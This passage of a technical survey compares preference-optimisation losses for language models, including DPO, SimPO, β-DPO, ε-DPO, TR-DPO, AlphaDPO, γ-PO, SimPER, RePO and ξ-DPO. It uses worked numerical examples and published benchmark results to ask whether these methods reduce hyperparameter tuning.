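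The reward has dropped out, so the developer needs only the two models. Rescaling over whole responses is as impractical here as in the derivation of DPO, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. In terms of logits $h$, the formula becomes a simple mixture:

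$$\text{softmax}\big[\,m\,h_{\beta} + (1-m)\,h_{\text{ref}}\,\big]$$

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens. The trained model gives them logits of 2 and 0, the reference model gives both a logit of 0, and β was 0.1 during training.

| $m$ | Mixed logits | Probability of the first token | β it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | infinite (the reference model) |
| 0.5 | 1, 0 | 73% | 0.2 |
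| 1 | 2, 0 | 88% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4, 0 | 98% | 0.05 |

Values of $m$ between 0 and 1 blend the two models. Values above 1 go past the trained model in the direction training moved it.

### Why the mixture is only approximate

Adjusting the probabilities one token at a time ignores the tokens that come later. Consider responses of two tokens, each of which is A or B, and a reference model that gives all four responses the same probability. The trained model starts with A or B equally often. After A, it again chooses evenly, but after B it writes A 90% of the time. With $m$ at 2, the exact formula squares the probabilities of the four responses and rescales them, which makes B the first token 62% of the time, because the very good response BA starts with B. The token-by-token version squares and rescales only the two equal probabilities for the first token, so B stays at 50%.

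The derivation also assumes that training reached the optimal policy for its β. Real training stops before that point. A DPO model retrained at half the β would weight the preference pairs differently, and mixing logits can't reproduce the effect of that reweighting.

Liu and colleagues tested how much these problems matter by training separate models at the β values that the mixtures imitate. In their main experiment, they trained a T5-Large model to summarise Reddit posts with a β of 0.1, then used $m$ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate β values from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for $m$ above 1, and both showed that a β of 0.1 had been too high.

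That is good evidence for policies trained with reinforcement learning, as these were, but the evidence for DPO is weaker. They applied the method to Zephyr 7B, a public chat model trained with DPO, and found that $m$ changed its behaviour smoothly. When asked how to make a fake credit card, the mixture gave instructions at $m = 0$ and refused firmly at $m = 1$. At $m = 10$ the refusal began to drop spaces and become ungrammatical. This test didn't compare the mixtures with Zephyr models retrained at other values of β, so it doesn't show how closely they match.

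Mixing requires running two models for every token, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Averaging the two models' weights into one model avoids this, but Liu and colleagues found that it lowered performance. They suggest using the mixture to guide the search. To choose among seven values of β, a developer would train one model, evaluate seven mixtures, and retrain at the one or two most promising values. That takes two or three training runs instead of seven. The learning rate still needs its own search, and the method has no equivalent for γ or λ. *DeRaDiff* extends the idea to diffusion models, which generate images, also to avoid repeated training.

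### Storing the mixture in one model

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, offer two ways to avoid keeping two full models. The first trains a single model to reproduce the mixture's predictions, so generating text takes no more compute than usual. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it that other developers had improved with 3,800 A100 hours of reinforcement learning. Training a model to reproduce a mixture of the two took only 200 steps with a batch size of 16.

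The improved version used 34% fewer tokens than the original on three sets of maths problems. With $m$ at 1.5, the new model used 37% fewer, and its accuracy was equal to or slightly better than the improved version's. The paper's headline figure, a 55% reduction from the original model without loss of performance, comes from applying the method twice with $m$ at 2. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the twice-treated model solved 29%, about the same as the original's 30% but well below the improved version's 37.5%.

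Their second method keeps $m$ adjustable after training. They insert a copy of the model's bottom layer, initialised to change nothing, and train only that layer. To generate text, the model processes each input with and without the extra layer and mixes the two sets of logits. A single set of weights holds both the trained and the reference model, but generation is still slower than usual and needs more memory. With DPO and $m = 1$, training this layer alone gave length-controlled win rates within a point of full DPO training on all four models they tried.

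The same experiment tests Liu and colleagues' original mixture on models trained with DPO, a test that had been missing. The table compares full DPO training with the mixture at $m = 2$, which approximates training with half the β.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, $m$ = 2 | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, $m$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 4.5% | 11.6% | 19.8% |
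| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.2% | 36.5% | 45.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2% | 28.6% | 26.2% | 36.3% |

For the two larger models, doubling $m$ added 8 to 13 points on both benchmarks without further training. This gain exceeds the whole spread among tuned losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, and it suggests that the original β was too high or the training too short. The results for the smaller models are less clear. Their AlpacaEval 2 scores with the mixture are identical in both raw and length-controlled win rate, which looks like a copying error. The Llama 3B model's score fell on AlpacaEval 2 but rose on Arena-Hard, so the fall may not be real. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on both benchmarks.

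The gains show that the mixture can improve a finished model, but Zhu and colleagues didn't retrain any of these models at half the β, so it's unknown whether the mixture predicts the result of retraining. A developer with a DPO model and its reference model can run the same check with only an evaluation before starting another search.

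## Settings that adjust during training

The best β and γ differ between datasets and may also change during a training run. Several methods therefore recalculate β or the target margin as training proceeds, mostly from log-probabilities already computed for training. But each method has its own settings, so it saves tuning only if those are easier to choose than the β or γ it adjusts.

### β-DPO sets β for each batch

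Wu and colleagues designed β-DPO after finding that low-gap data favoured a low β and high-gap data a high one. Their rule uses the policy's own scaled reward gap, $M_i = \beta_0\Delta_i$, as a rough measure of how far apart the two responses in pair $i$ are in quality. Here $\beta_0$ is a starting value that the developer chooses, usually 0.1. Each training step adds four operations to ordinary DPO:

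1. Calculate $M_i$ for every pair in the batch.

2. Update a running mean $M_0$ and a running standard deviation $s$ of these gaps. With a momentum of 0.9, the new value is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the current batch's.

3. Draw 80% of the pairs at random, giving each a weight of $e^{-(M_i - M_0)^2/2s^2}$. The draw tends to leave out pairs far from the running mean. Wu and colleagues regard very large gaps as uninformative and very negative ones as possible labelling errors.

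4. Set β for all the remaining pairs, whose average gap is $\bar M$:

$$\beta = \beta_0\,\big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar M - M_0)\big]$$

The setting α controls how strongly β responds, and an α of zero keeps β fixed.

As an example, suppose a batch has five pairs, $\beta_0$ is 0.1 and α is 0.6. Before the step, the running mean is 1 and the running standard deviation is 2.

| Unscaled gap | $M_i$ | Weight in the draw | Outcome |
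|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 0.58 | kept |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 | kept |
| 20 | 2 | 0.90 | kept |
| 30 | 3 | 0.64 | kept |
| 50 | 5 | 0.15 | left out |

The five gaps have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the running mean becomes 1.1 and the running standard deviation stays at 2. The draw keeps four pairs, and about two times in three the pair it leaves out is the one with a gap of 50. The other four have an average $M_i$ of 1.25, so

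$$\beta = 0.1 \times \big[1 + 0.6 \times (1.25 - 1.1)\big] = 0.109$$

Without the filter, β would have been 0.154. One extreme pair would have raised it by half.

Because $M_0$ follows the batch averages, $\bar M - M_0$ stays close to zero over many batches. β therefore fluctuates around $\beta_0$ and does not move towards a better value. If a developer sets $\beta_0$ to 0.1 when the best value is 0.01, β will still be about 0.1 at the end of the run.

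Wu and colleagues also tried giving each pair its own β, but this worked badly. On a mixture with 40% high-gap pairs, the win rate was 17%, compared with 29% for DPO and 35% for β-DPO. They blame outliers, which receive extreme values of β. In the example above, the pair with $M_i = -1$ would have a β of −0.026, and a negative β trains the policy to prefer the rejected response. The published formula sets no lower limit on β, so a developer may have to add one.

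Part of β-DPO's improvement over DPO comes from its filter rather than from changing β. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the win rate was 51.5% with DPO, 53.4% with the filter alone, 55.2% with the changing β alone and 57.1% with both. For the 410-million-parameter model, the filter contributed more than the changing β.

### Why the micro-batch size matters

A batch of long responses often doesn't fit on a GPU, so training code splits it into micro-batches of a few pairs, calculates a gradient on each and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The split doesn't change the result for ordinary DPO, but Lee and colleagues object that it strongly affects β-DPO, which relies on statistics of the pairs processed together.

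They don't measure the effect, but arithmetic supports them. Suppose the scaled gaps have a standard deviation of 2 and α is 0.6. The average of 64 random pairs typically differs from the long-run mean by 0.25, which changes β by 15%. The average of four pairs typically differs by 1, which changes β by 60%. The running mean also becomes noisier, because a momentum of 0.9 gives most of the weight to the last ten or so updates, which at four pairs each cover about 40 pairs instead of 640. With one pair per micro-batch, β-DPO becomes the per-pair version that performed badly. Two developers with the same settings but different GPUs could therefore get different models.

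A longer record of recent reward gaps would reduce the problem. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method, γ-PO, which keeps a queue of recent gaps because small batches can give a biased picture of the dataset. The team includes β-DPO's lead author, but the queue is part of γ-PO, not a response to Lee and colleagues.

### ε-DPO tests a slightly different β

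Lee and colleagues' method, ε-DPO, gives each pair the current β, a slightly lower one or a slightly higher one.

$$\beta^- = \frac{\beta}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \beta^+ = \frac{\beta}{1-\varepsilon}$$

The method estimates how strongly a policy trained at each of three β values would favour the chosen response. It approximates these policies by mixing the policy's logits with the reference model's, so it doesn't train extra models. For each pair, it compares $z$, the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's, across the three values.

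- If $z$ is highest at $\beta^-$ and lowest at $\beta^+$, the pair uses $\beta^-$.
- If $z$ is lowest at $\beta^-$ and highest at $\beta^+$, the pair uses $\beta^+$.
- In any other case, the pair keeps the current β.

After the step, the average of the values that the pairs used becomes the current β for the next batch.

Differentiating the logit mixture shows what this test responds to. For a small ε,

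$$z(\beta^-) - z(\beta) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\big[\Delta - (K_w - K_l)\big]$$

where Δ is the unscaled reward gap. $K_w$ and $K_l$ are the KL divergences between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions, added up along the chosen and the rejected response. A wide gap therefore tends to lower β and a small or negative gap tends to raise it.

β-DPO does the opposite, since it raises β when gaps are wide. Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference on models trained with DPO, where the pairs for which ε-DPO would raise β had smaller average gaps than those for which it would lower it. They argue that confusing pairs deserve a stronger gradient, which a higher β provides, and that the policy's gap is a poor measure of quality anyway. In one of their examples, a user asks about the singer Bessie Smith and the chosen response offers little more than links. The policy nevertheless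 favours it by a gap of 88, so β-DPO would raise β on a pair whose label may well be wrong. They selected their examples from the extremes, so these cases can't show how often the gap misleads.

With ε at 0.01, the value Lee and colleagues selected, the highest and lowest β in a batch differ by only 2%, although they credit the improvement in scores to control at the level of single pairs. The shared β can change much more over the course of training. Suppose β starts at 0.01, and in each batch of 128 pairs the test lowers it for 70, raises it for 38 and leaves it unchanged for 20. β then falls by 0.24% per step, and after the roughly 470 steps of one epoch on 60,000 pairs it is about 0.003. If the test moved β in the same direction for every pair at every step, β would change by a factor of about 100.

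So the gain may come mostly from a gradual change in β that applies to every pair. Training DPO with β following the same path, but with one value for all pairs at each step, would check this. Lee and colleagues don't report such a run. If it did as well, a simple schedule could replace the per-pair test.

The method reuses logits from the usual passes through the two models, so it needs no extra passes. It does need the reference model's logits for every token in the vocabulary, whereas with ordinary DPO, developers can calculate one number per response in advance and then unload the reference model. Lee and colleagues say developers could store the logits in advance too, but for a 500-token response and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means storing 64 million numbers.

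### TR-DPO moves the reference model

TR-DPO keeps β fixed and changes the reference model during training. One version replaces the reference model with the current policy at regular intervals, and the other moves its parameters partway towards the policy's. After a full replacement, the two models are identical, so every reward gap returns to zero and every pair returns to its initial weight of 1/2. The deviation penalty then covers only the movement since the last replacement, and no term in the loss limits the total distance from the original model.

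Lee and colleagues compared TR-DPO with DPO and ε-DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using Anthropic's dialogue data and four values of β. Both versions of TR-DPO moved further from the original model than the other two methods. At the same KL divergence, ε-DPO had the higher win rate. The researchers tested only one replacement interval, 128 steps, and one mixing weight, 0.6, so TR-DPO may perform better when tuned.

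The AlpacaEval 2 results are less one-sided. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the two versions of TR-DPO had raw win rates of 47.2% and 46.8%, against 44.9% for ε-DPO. ε-DPO led only after correcting for answer length, which suggests that TR-DPO's answers were longer.

### AlphaDPO and γ-PO set a margin for each pair

SimPO asks every pair to reach the same target margin γ. In *AlphaDPO*, Wu and colleagues replace it with

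$$\gamma_i = \gamma + \alpha\,\frac{M_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $M_i$ is the scaled DPO gap of pair $i$, and μ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these gaps. (This α has no connection with the α in β-DPO.) With γ at 0.5 and α at 0.2, a pair two standard deviations above the mean has a margin of 0.9, and a pair two below has 0.1. The average margin is still γ, so α spreads the margins out but can't correct a badly chosen γ. The method also brings back the reference model that SimPO had removed.

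A pair normally loses influence as its gap widens, and α slows that decline because the margin grows with the gap. In the simplest form of the loss, without the division by length or by standard deviation, an α of 1 would make the policy's log-probabilities cancel, and each pair would keep the same weight throughout training. In DPO the pairs' weights do decline, although Wu and colleagues describe an α of 1 as equivalent to DPO.

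The training code must treat $\gamma_i$ as a constant when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise the policy can lower the loss by shrinking its own margin. When Wu and colleagues removed this safeguard, the length-controlled win rate of one Llama 3 model fell from 58.7% to 2.7%. Setting $\gamma$ to zero in the same model lowered the win rate to 51.2%, so the adaptive part of the margin doesn't replace the constant $\gamma$.

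γ-PO also gives wider margins to pairs with wider gaps. For each batch, Sun and colleagues choose the margins that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_i -\log\sigma(r_i - \gamma_i) \;+\; \tau\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[p \,\|\, \text{uniform}\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

where $r_i$ is the scaled gap of pair $i$ and $n$ is the number of pairs. The margins must average $\gamma_0$, a starting value that the developer chooses. The first term moves margin away from pairs with small gaps, where it costs most, and the second keeps the margins similar. A larger τ makes them more alike, and an infinite τ gives back SimPO. Sun and colleagues want close pairs to have less influence because their labels are more likely to be wrong.

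At the minimum, the margins satisfy

$$\gamma_i \;\propto\; \exp\Big[-\frac{\gamma_0}{\tau}\,\sigma(\gamma_i - r_i)\Big]$$

Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest margin is at most $e^{\gamma_0/\tau}$ times the smallest. For Llama 3, Sun and colleagues used a $\gamma_0$ of 0.4 and a τ of 10, so the largest margin can be only about 4% above the smallest. Some SimPO code multiplies the margin by β. If theirs does, $\gamma_0$ is really 4 and the limit is about 49%.

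On the first reading, γ-PO is nearly identical to SimPO with the same γ. Yet for Gemma 2, where the limit on margin changes is only 2.5%, Sun and colleagues report an Arena-Hard score of 62.0%, against 55.3% for SimPO. Such small changes seem unlikely to produce that gain. Either the margins vary more than the published formula allows, or much of the difference comes from the hyperparameter search or from noise.

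### Uncertainty-normalised margins learn a scale for each prompt

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* uses datasets in which people also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response. The loss asks for a wider margin when the preference is stronger, then divides by a scale $q$ that depends on the prompt:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta - \tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

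Here $k$ is the recorded strength and $\tau$ converts it into a margin. The required gap is $\tau k/\beta$ for any $q$, so $q$ only affects how sharply the loss changes around that gap. In another version, the loss divides $\beta\Delta$ by $q$ but not the margin, so a prompt with a larger $q$ requires a wider gap.

| $\beta\Delta = 3$, $\tau k = 1$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Scale divides gap and margin | 4 | 1 |
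| Scale divides gap only | 5 | 0.5 |

Most prompts have only one pair of responses, and one pair can't determine both a reward gap and a scale. The method therefore estimates $q$ from many prompts before the final training run. It splits the prompts into five groups and trains five auxiliary policies, each on four of the groups. Each auxiliary policy scores the pairs in the group it hasn't seen. A small network then learns to use features of the prompt to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 that fits the difference between these scores and the margins. The method freezes this network and uses its predictions to train the final policy, so the setting varies between prompts but stays fixed for each prompt during that run.

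The learned scale may reflect errors in the auxiliary policies as well as uncertainty among people. Response length is one possible source of error, because two prompts with identical preferences per token can have different scales if the responses to one vary more in length. The best-performing version therefore divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the HelpSteer3 dataset, and a separate reward model compared the answers with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. The full method won 65.3% of these comparisons. With $q$ fixed at 1, it won 56.6%, and SimPO won 58.9%. The model with the learned scale beat the one with the fixed scale in 57.7% of direct comparisons. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rates were 21.6% for the full method, 17.8% with $q$ fixed at 1 and 16.4% for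 DPO.

The learned scale seems to help, though each model in the main comparisons was trained with only one random seed. The method also needs five additional training runs, which a developer could instead use to try five more values of β for DPO. It is unknown which use of those runs is better, because the comparisons match the methods on training of the final policy, not on total computation.

### Mutual information as a signal for the margin

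Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, propose a method called RMiPO that sets each pair's margin without a reference model. They argue that a response's log-probability is a poor guide because it mixes relevance with popularity. A bland reply such as "That's a great question" is probable after almost any prompt. RMiPO therefore uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response:

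$$\text{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$

Let $d$ be the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected one's. The margin is

$$\gamma_i = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,d)}$$

With $\gamma_{\min}$ at 0.5 and $\gamma_{\max}$ at 1.5, the margin is 1.5 when $d$ is zero or negative, 0.87 when $d$ is 1, and 0.55 when $d$ is 3. The log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by 10 or more, so the formula probably acts much like a switch between the two limits.

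The rule gives wide margins to pairs that the policy does not yet separate well, while AlphaDPO and γ-PO give them to pairs that it already separates. As with β-DPO and ε-DPO, researchers report gains from opposing rules. The rules use different signals, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but higher scores alone can't show that a rule's rationale is correct.

Liao and colleagues adjust only γ because, in their analysis, β merely rescales the gradient and doesn't change where training would end. But β does change the endpoint whenever judges disagree, because DPO's ideal gap then shrinks as β rises. β also mattered in their own experiment, where a Mistral 7B model trained with DPO did fairly well on MT-Bench at a β of 0.01 but much worse at the other values they tried, sometimes worse than before DPO.

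The RMiPO paper reports that the method reduces training costs by 15–20%. It also reports that SimPO saves about 20% compared with DPO by dropping the reference model, so RMiPO's saving probably comes from the same change. This saving makes each run cheaper but does not reduce the number of runs in a hyperparameter search.

### Settings removed and added

The next table lists the main numbers that a developer has to choose for each method.

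| Method | Modifies | Still needs | Adds | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | DPO | starting β | α, momentum, share of pairs kept | α and the share, but not momentum |
| ε-DPO | DPO | starting β | ε | ε (three values), starting β (four values) |
| TR-DPO | DPO | β | update interval or mixing weight | β, in Lee and colleagues' comparison |
| AlphaDPO | SimPO | β, γ | α | all three |
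| γ-PO | SimPO | β, starting γ | τ, sample size and steps for calculating margins | τ |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | DPO | β | τ, limits and penalty for $q$, number of groups | learned against constant $q$ |
| RMiPO | SimPO | β | $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ in place of γ | β and γ in DPO and SimPO |

None of these methods has fewer settings than the loss it modifies. RMiPO replaces γ with two numbers. β-DPO introduces $M_0$, which ordinary DPO doesn't have, and sets it with a running mean so that developers don't have to choose it by hand. The running mean had a win rate of 57.1%, against 53.2% to 56.8% for the six fixed values that Wu and colleagues tried.

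An additional setting does little harm if one default works everywhere. The evidence for such a default is strongest for ε, since 0.01 performed best for both models that Lee and colleagues tuned. For β-DPO, a changing β beat a fixed one at all the values of α that Wu and colleagues tried, and performance peaked with α between 0.6 and 1.0. They describe the method as insensitive to the share of pairs it keeps, but they report in their appendix that the best share differs between model sizes, and they recommend tuning it.

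The margin settings look harder to choose. Wu and colleagues recommend a default α of 0.05 for AlphaDPO, but used 0.2 for both Llama 3 models. The best α also depended on the benchmark, and they list the need to tune it by hand as a limitation. Sun and colleagues used values of τ from 3 to 20. They say τ affects results significantly and hope to eliminate it.

### Higher scores and less tuning

Most of the evidence for these methods is higher scores. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, reported in the papers that introduce or compare the methods.

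| Method | Original loss | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| β-DPO | 40.4% (DPO) | 43.4% |
| TR-DPO, better version | 40.3% (DPO) | 43.5% |
| ε-DPO | 40.3% (DPO) | 46.4% |
| AlphaDPO | 43.8% (SimPO) | 46.6% |
| γ-PO, data from a stronger reward model | 54.3% (SimPO) | 55.4% |

Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so γ-PO's gain could be due to chance, while ε-DPO's is probably real. But the table contains only the best or selected runs, so it can't show how much a poor choice of settings would lower the scores.

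The published searches were no smaller than those for the original losses. For AlphaDPO, Wu and colleagues list two values of β, three of γ and four of α, which makes 24 combinations per learning rate, the same number as they list for SimPO. None of the four γ values they finally used is on that list, so the real search was probably larger. Lee and colleagues trained 12 combinations of ε and the learning rate per model. They took their starting β of 0.01 from Meng and colleagues' earlier search for DPO, and anyone using a new model or dataset would have to repeat that search.

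A direct test would train the fixed and the adjusting method over the same range of starting values and compare how far each method's scores fall below its best. Lee and colleagues came close by running DPO and ε-DPO at four values of β. They compared win rates at a given KL divergence but did not examine whether ε-DPO depended less on its starting value.

Wu and colleagues' experiment with mixed data is another partial test. They raised the share of high-gap pairs from 10% to 40%, the kind of change β-DPO should compensate for. DPO's win rate fell 21 points, from 50.2% to 29.2%, and β-DPO's fell 23 points, from 57.7% to 34.9%. β-DPO scored higher on every mixture but was no less sensitive to the change in data.

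Results from another group suggest that β-DPO's settings don't transfer well either. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins*, β-DPO won only about 25% of comparisons with DPO for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it won 9%, and its answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. The researchers took the settings for existing methods from the literature or from earlier development and did not retune them exhaustively, so β-DPO would probably have done much better with a careful search. γ-PO, applied to DPO under the same conditions, came within about five percentage points of an even split with DPO. It may have been safer because it changes so little.

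## Losses with fewer settings

Methods that adjust β or γ during training all bring settings of their own. Other researchers have rewritten the loss so that one or more settings disappear. Three of the resulting losses, SimPER, RePO and ξ-DPO, start from the same quantities as SimPO, the length-normalised log-probabilities of the two responses:

$$a_w = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}, \qquad a_l = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}, \qquad \Delta = a_w - a_l$$

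None of these losses needs a reference model. The running example is a pair with $a_w = -1.0$, $a_l = -1.5$ and Δ = 0.5. The typical token has a probability of 0.37 in the chosen response and 0.22 in the rejected one.

### SimPER compares probabilities, not logarithms

A difference between logarithms has no natural scale, so SimPO needs β to set one and γ to say how large the difference should be. SimPER turns the logarithms back into probabilities before subtracting:

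$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -e^{a_w} + e^{a_l}$$

Each exponential is the typical probability of a token in that response, or the inverse of the response's perplexity. Both exponentials lie between 0 and 1, so the loss cannot fall below −1, and it has no settings. For the example pair, the loss is −0.368 + 0.223 = −0.145.

The exponentials also set how strongly each response counts. SimPER pushes $a_w$ up with a strength of $e^{a_w}$ and $a_l$ down with a strength of $e^{a_l}$, here 0.37 and 0.22, whereas SimPO pushes both equally. When $a_l$ has fallen to −4, the push on it is only 0.02. Xiao and colleagues argue that this keeps the rejected response from dominating training and pulling the chosen one down too. SimPER's loss also depends on how a gap is reached, while SimPO's does not. A gap of 1.8 gives a SimPER loss of −0.31 if the chosen response stays at −1.0, but −0.25 if it falls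 to −1.2.

Xiao and colleagues' theoretical argument is weaker. SimPER's loss only sets an upper limit on the total variation distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the policy and the source of the chosen responses. They say that SimPER approximately minimises this distance, but minimising the loss can lead to a different policy. Suppose, ignoring the rejected responses and the length normalisation, that the source writes answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A policy that copies these shares has a distance of zero, but SimPER's loss is lowest for a policy that always writes A. Concentrating on the most common good answer may well suit a chat model, and Xiao and colleagues count it as an advantage. However, SimPER and SFT then have different ideal policies, although the paper says that in theory they share one.

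### Reruns of SimPER

In the original experiments, SimPER beat SimPO on all four models. Two other groups have since trained models with SimPER, and both got much lower scores. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same training data as the original experiments for three of its four comparisons and searched the same four learning rates. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

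| Starting model | SimPER, original | SimPO, original | SimPER, rerun | SimPO, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT only | 22.4% | 21.5% | 13.2% | 21.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 37.8% | 32.1% | 24.5% | 32.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT only | 25.2% | 22.0% | not run | not run |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 48.5% | 44.7% | 37.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, data from a stronger reward model | not run | not run | 41.8% | 50.7% |

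The rerun reproduces SimPO's scores to within about a point, so the benchmark and the data can't explain why SimPER's are 9 to 13 points lower. Fan and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned Mistral model with SimPER and got 24.3%, almost the same as the other rerun. However, they appear to have used only one learning rate.

Both groups were promoting rival losses, which is a reason for caution, but they agree on the Mistral model, which makes a careless run less likely. SimPO's larger search can't explain its lead either. Picking the best of 72 noisy runs instead of the best of 4 would add perhaps 1 or 2 points, but SimPO leads by 6 to 9 points in the reruns. Xiao and colleagues also seem to have reused published scores for the older methods, since their SimPO and DPO results for the Mistral models match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal. A difference between the two training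 setups may therefore have favoured SimPER.

Fan and colleagues blame the missing margin. That is possible, but they didn't test it by adding a margin to SimPER.

The reruns covered only chat benchmarks, where it now looks doubtful that SimPER matches a tuned SimPO. SimPER's largest advantage in the original experiments was on the GSM8K maths problems, which have not yet been rerun. The SFT-only Llama 3 model scored 51.0% on them after SimPER and 31.5% after SimPO. This fits the argument that SimPER protects the chosen response, which in maths data is often the correct solution.

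### RePO keeps only the margin

RePO (ReLU-based Preference Optimization) removes β by making it infinite. Write SimPO's margin as a required gap per token, $\gamma' = \gamma/\beta$, and divide the loss by β, which makes little difference to Adam. Then

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + e^{\beta(\gamma' - \Delta)}\Big) \;\longrightarrow\; \max(0,\; \gamma' - \Delta) \qquad \text{as } \beta \to \infty$$

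For a gap of 0.3 and a required gap of 0.5, the left side is 0.46 when β is 2 and 0.21 when β is 10, and it approaches 0.2 as β grows. Wu and colleagues use the right side as their loss. It is the hinge loss from SLiC-HF with length normalisation added and the SFT term removed, so γ′ is the only setting left.

Each pair has full weight until its gap reaches γ′ and no weight after that. The example pair has a gap of exactly 0.5, so its loss is 0 when γ′ is 0.5. In a 467-step run with γ′ at 0.4, the share of pairs past the cutoff rose from 48% at step 200 to 58% at step 400.

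RePO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO in all four of their comparisons.

| Starting model | SimPO | RePO | γ′ used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.8% | 46.7% | 0.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, data from a stronger reward model | 55.6% | 57.7% | 0.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2% | 30.4% | 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.4% | 73.6% | 0.4 |

RePO's leads are small compared with the standard error of about 1.5 points per score, but it has one setting fewer than SimPO, so it would be worthwhile even if it only matched SimPO's scores.

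Wu and colleagues recommend a default of 0.5, which they say performs comparably to SimPO on Llama, Mistral and Gemma. This is plausible because 0.5 lies between the two values they selected, 0.4 and 0.6. But the scores in the table come from those two values, and 0.5 isn't among the four they list for their search. All four datasets also use the same prompts, with responses sampled from the model being trained. Human-written pairs, or pairs from other models, could have quite different gaps.

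They also describe RePO as highly sensitive to γ′. As they raised it from 0 to 1, the win rate rose and then fell. The hard cutoff also makes the weight of any single pair more sensitive to γ′. Moving γ′ from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the example pair's weight from zero to full. In SimPO with β at 2, the same change would only raise it from 0.35 to 0.55.

The proposed extensions to RePO reintroduce settings. In one experiment, lowering γ′ steadily from 1.0 to 0.2 during the epoch improved the results, but this requires a start value and an end value. Another version, RePO++, keeps the cutoff and restores SimPO's sigmoid weighting below it, which also brings back β.

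They found that the average gap in a training batch tracked over-optimisation about as well as the KL divergence does, and measuring it requires no reference model. This may help even developers who use a different loss, though they still have to judge some answers to find out which average gap is too large.

The paper's theoretical case is less useful. Wu and colleagues prove that the hinge is the tightest convex function lying below the loss that counts wrongly ordered pairs, and suggest that this protects RePO from poor local minima. But the hinge is convex in the gap, not in the network's weights, so the proof doesn't rule out poor local minima when training the network. The proof also concerns a cutoff at zero, so it doesn't help with choosing γ′.

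### ξ-DPO turns the gap into a ratio

Fan and colleagues remove β by division. They first replace SimPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the scaled gap and its target, $(\beta\Delta - \gamma)^2$. They then divide the two rewards, $\beta a_w$ and $\beta a_l$, by the absolute value of their sum. β appears above and below the line and cancels:

$$m = \frac{\beta a_w - \beta a_l}{|\beta a_w + \beta a_l|} = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}$$

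Log-probabilities are never positive, so $m$ always lies between −1 and 1. The final loss compares it with a target ξ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \big[\phi(\xi - m)\big]^2$$

The function φ (a leaky ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones almost to zero. Without φ, the squared term would pull pairs that had passed the target back towards it. Removing φ cut one Llama 3 model's length-controlled win rate from 57.5% to 21.7%, lower than before preference training. The exact amount of shrinkage hardly matters, since setting negative numbers to exactly zero gave 57.2%.

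For the example pair, $m$ is 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. With ξ at 0.35, the loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$.

The ξ-DPO paper calls the change from logistic to squared loss an equivalent transformation. The change preserves the order of preferences, but it introduces a finite target that the logistic loss doesn't have. This makes ξ-DPO closer to a one-sided IPO than to SimPO.

The next table puts three pairs through the three losses. All three have the same gap of 0.5, so SimPO would treat them identically.

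| $a_w$, $a_l$ | SimPER | RePO, γ′ = 0.5 | ξ-DPO, ξ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2, −0.7 | −0.322 | 0 | about 0 |
| −1.0, −1.5 | −0.145 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| −3.0, −3.5 | −0.020 | 0 | 0.0746 |

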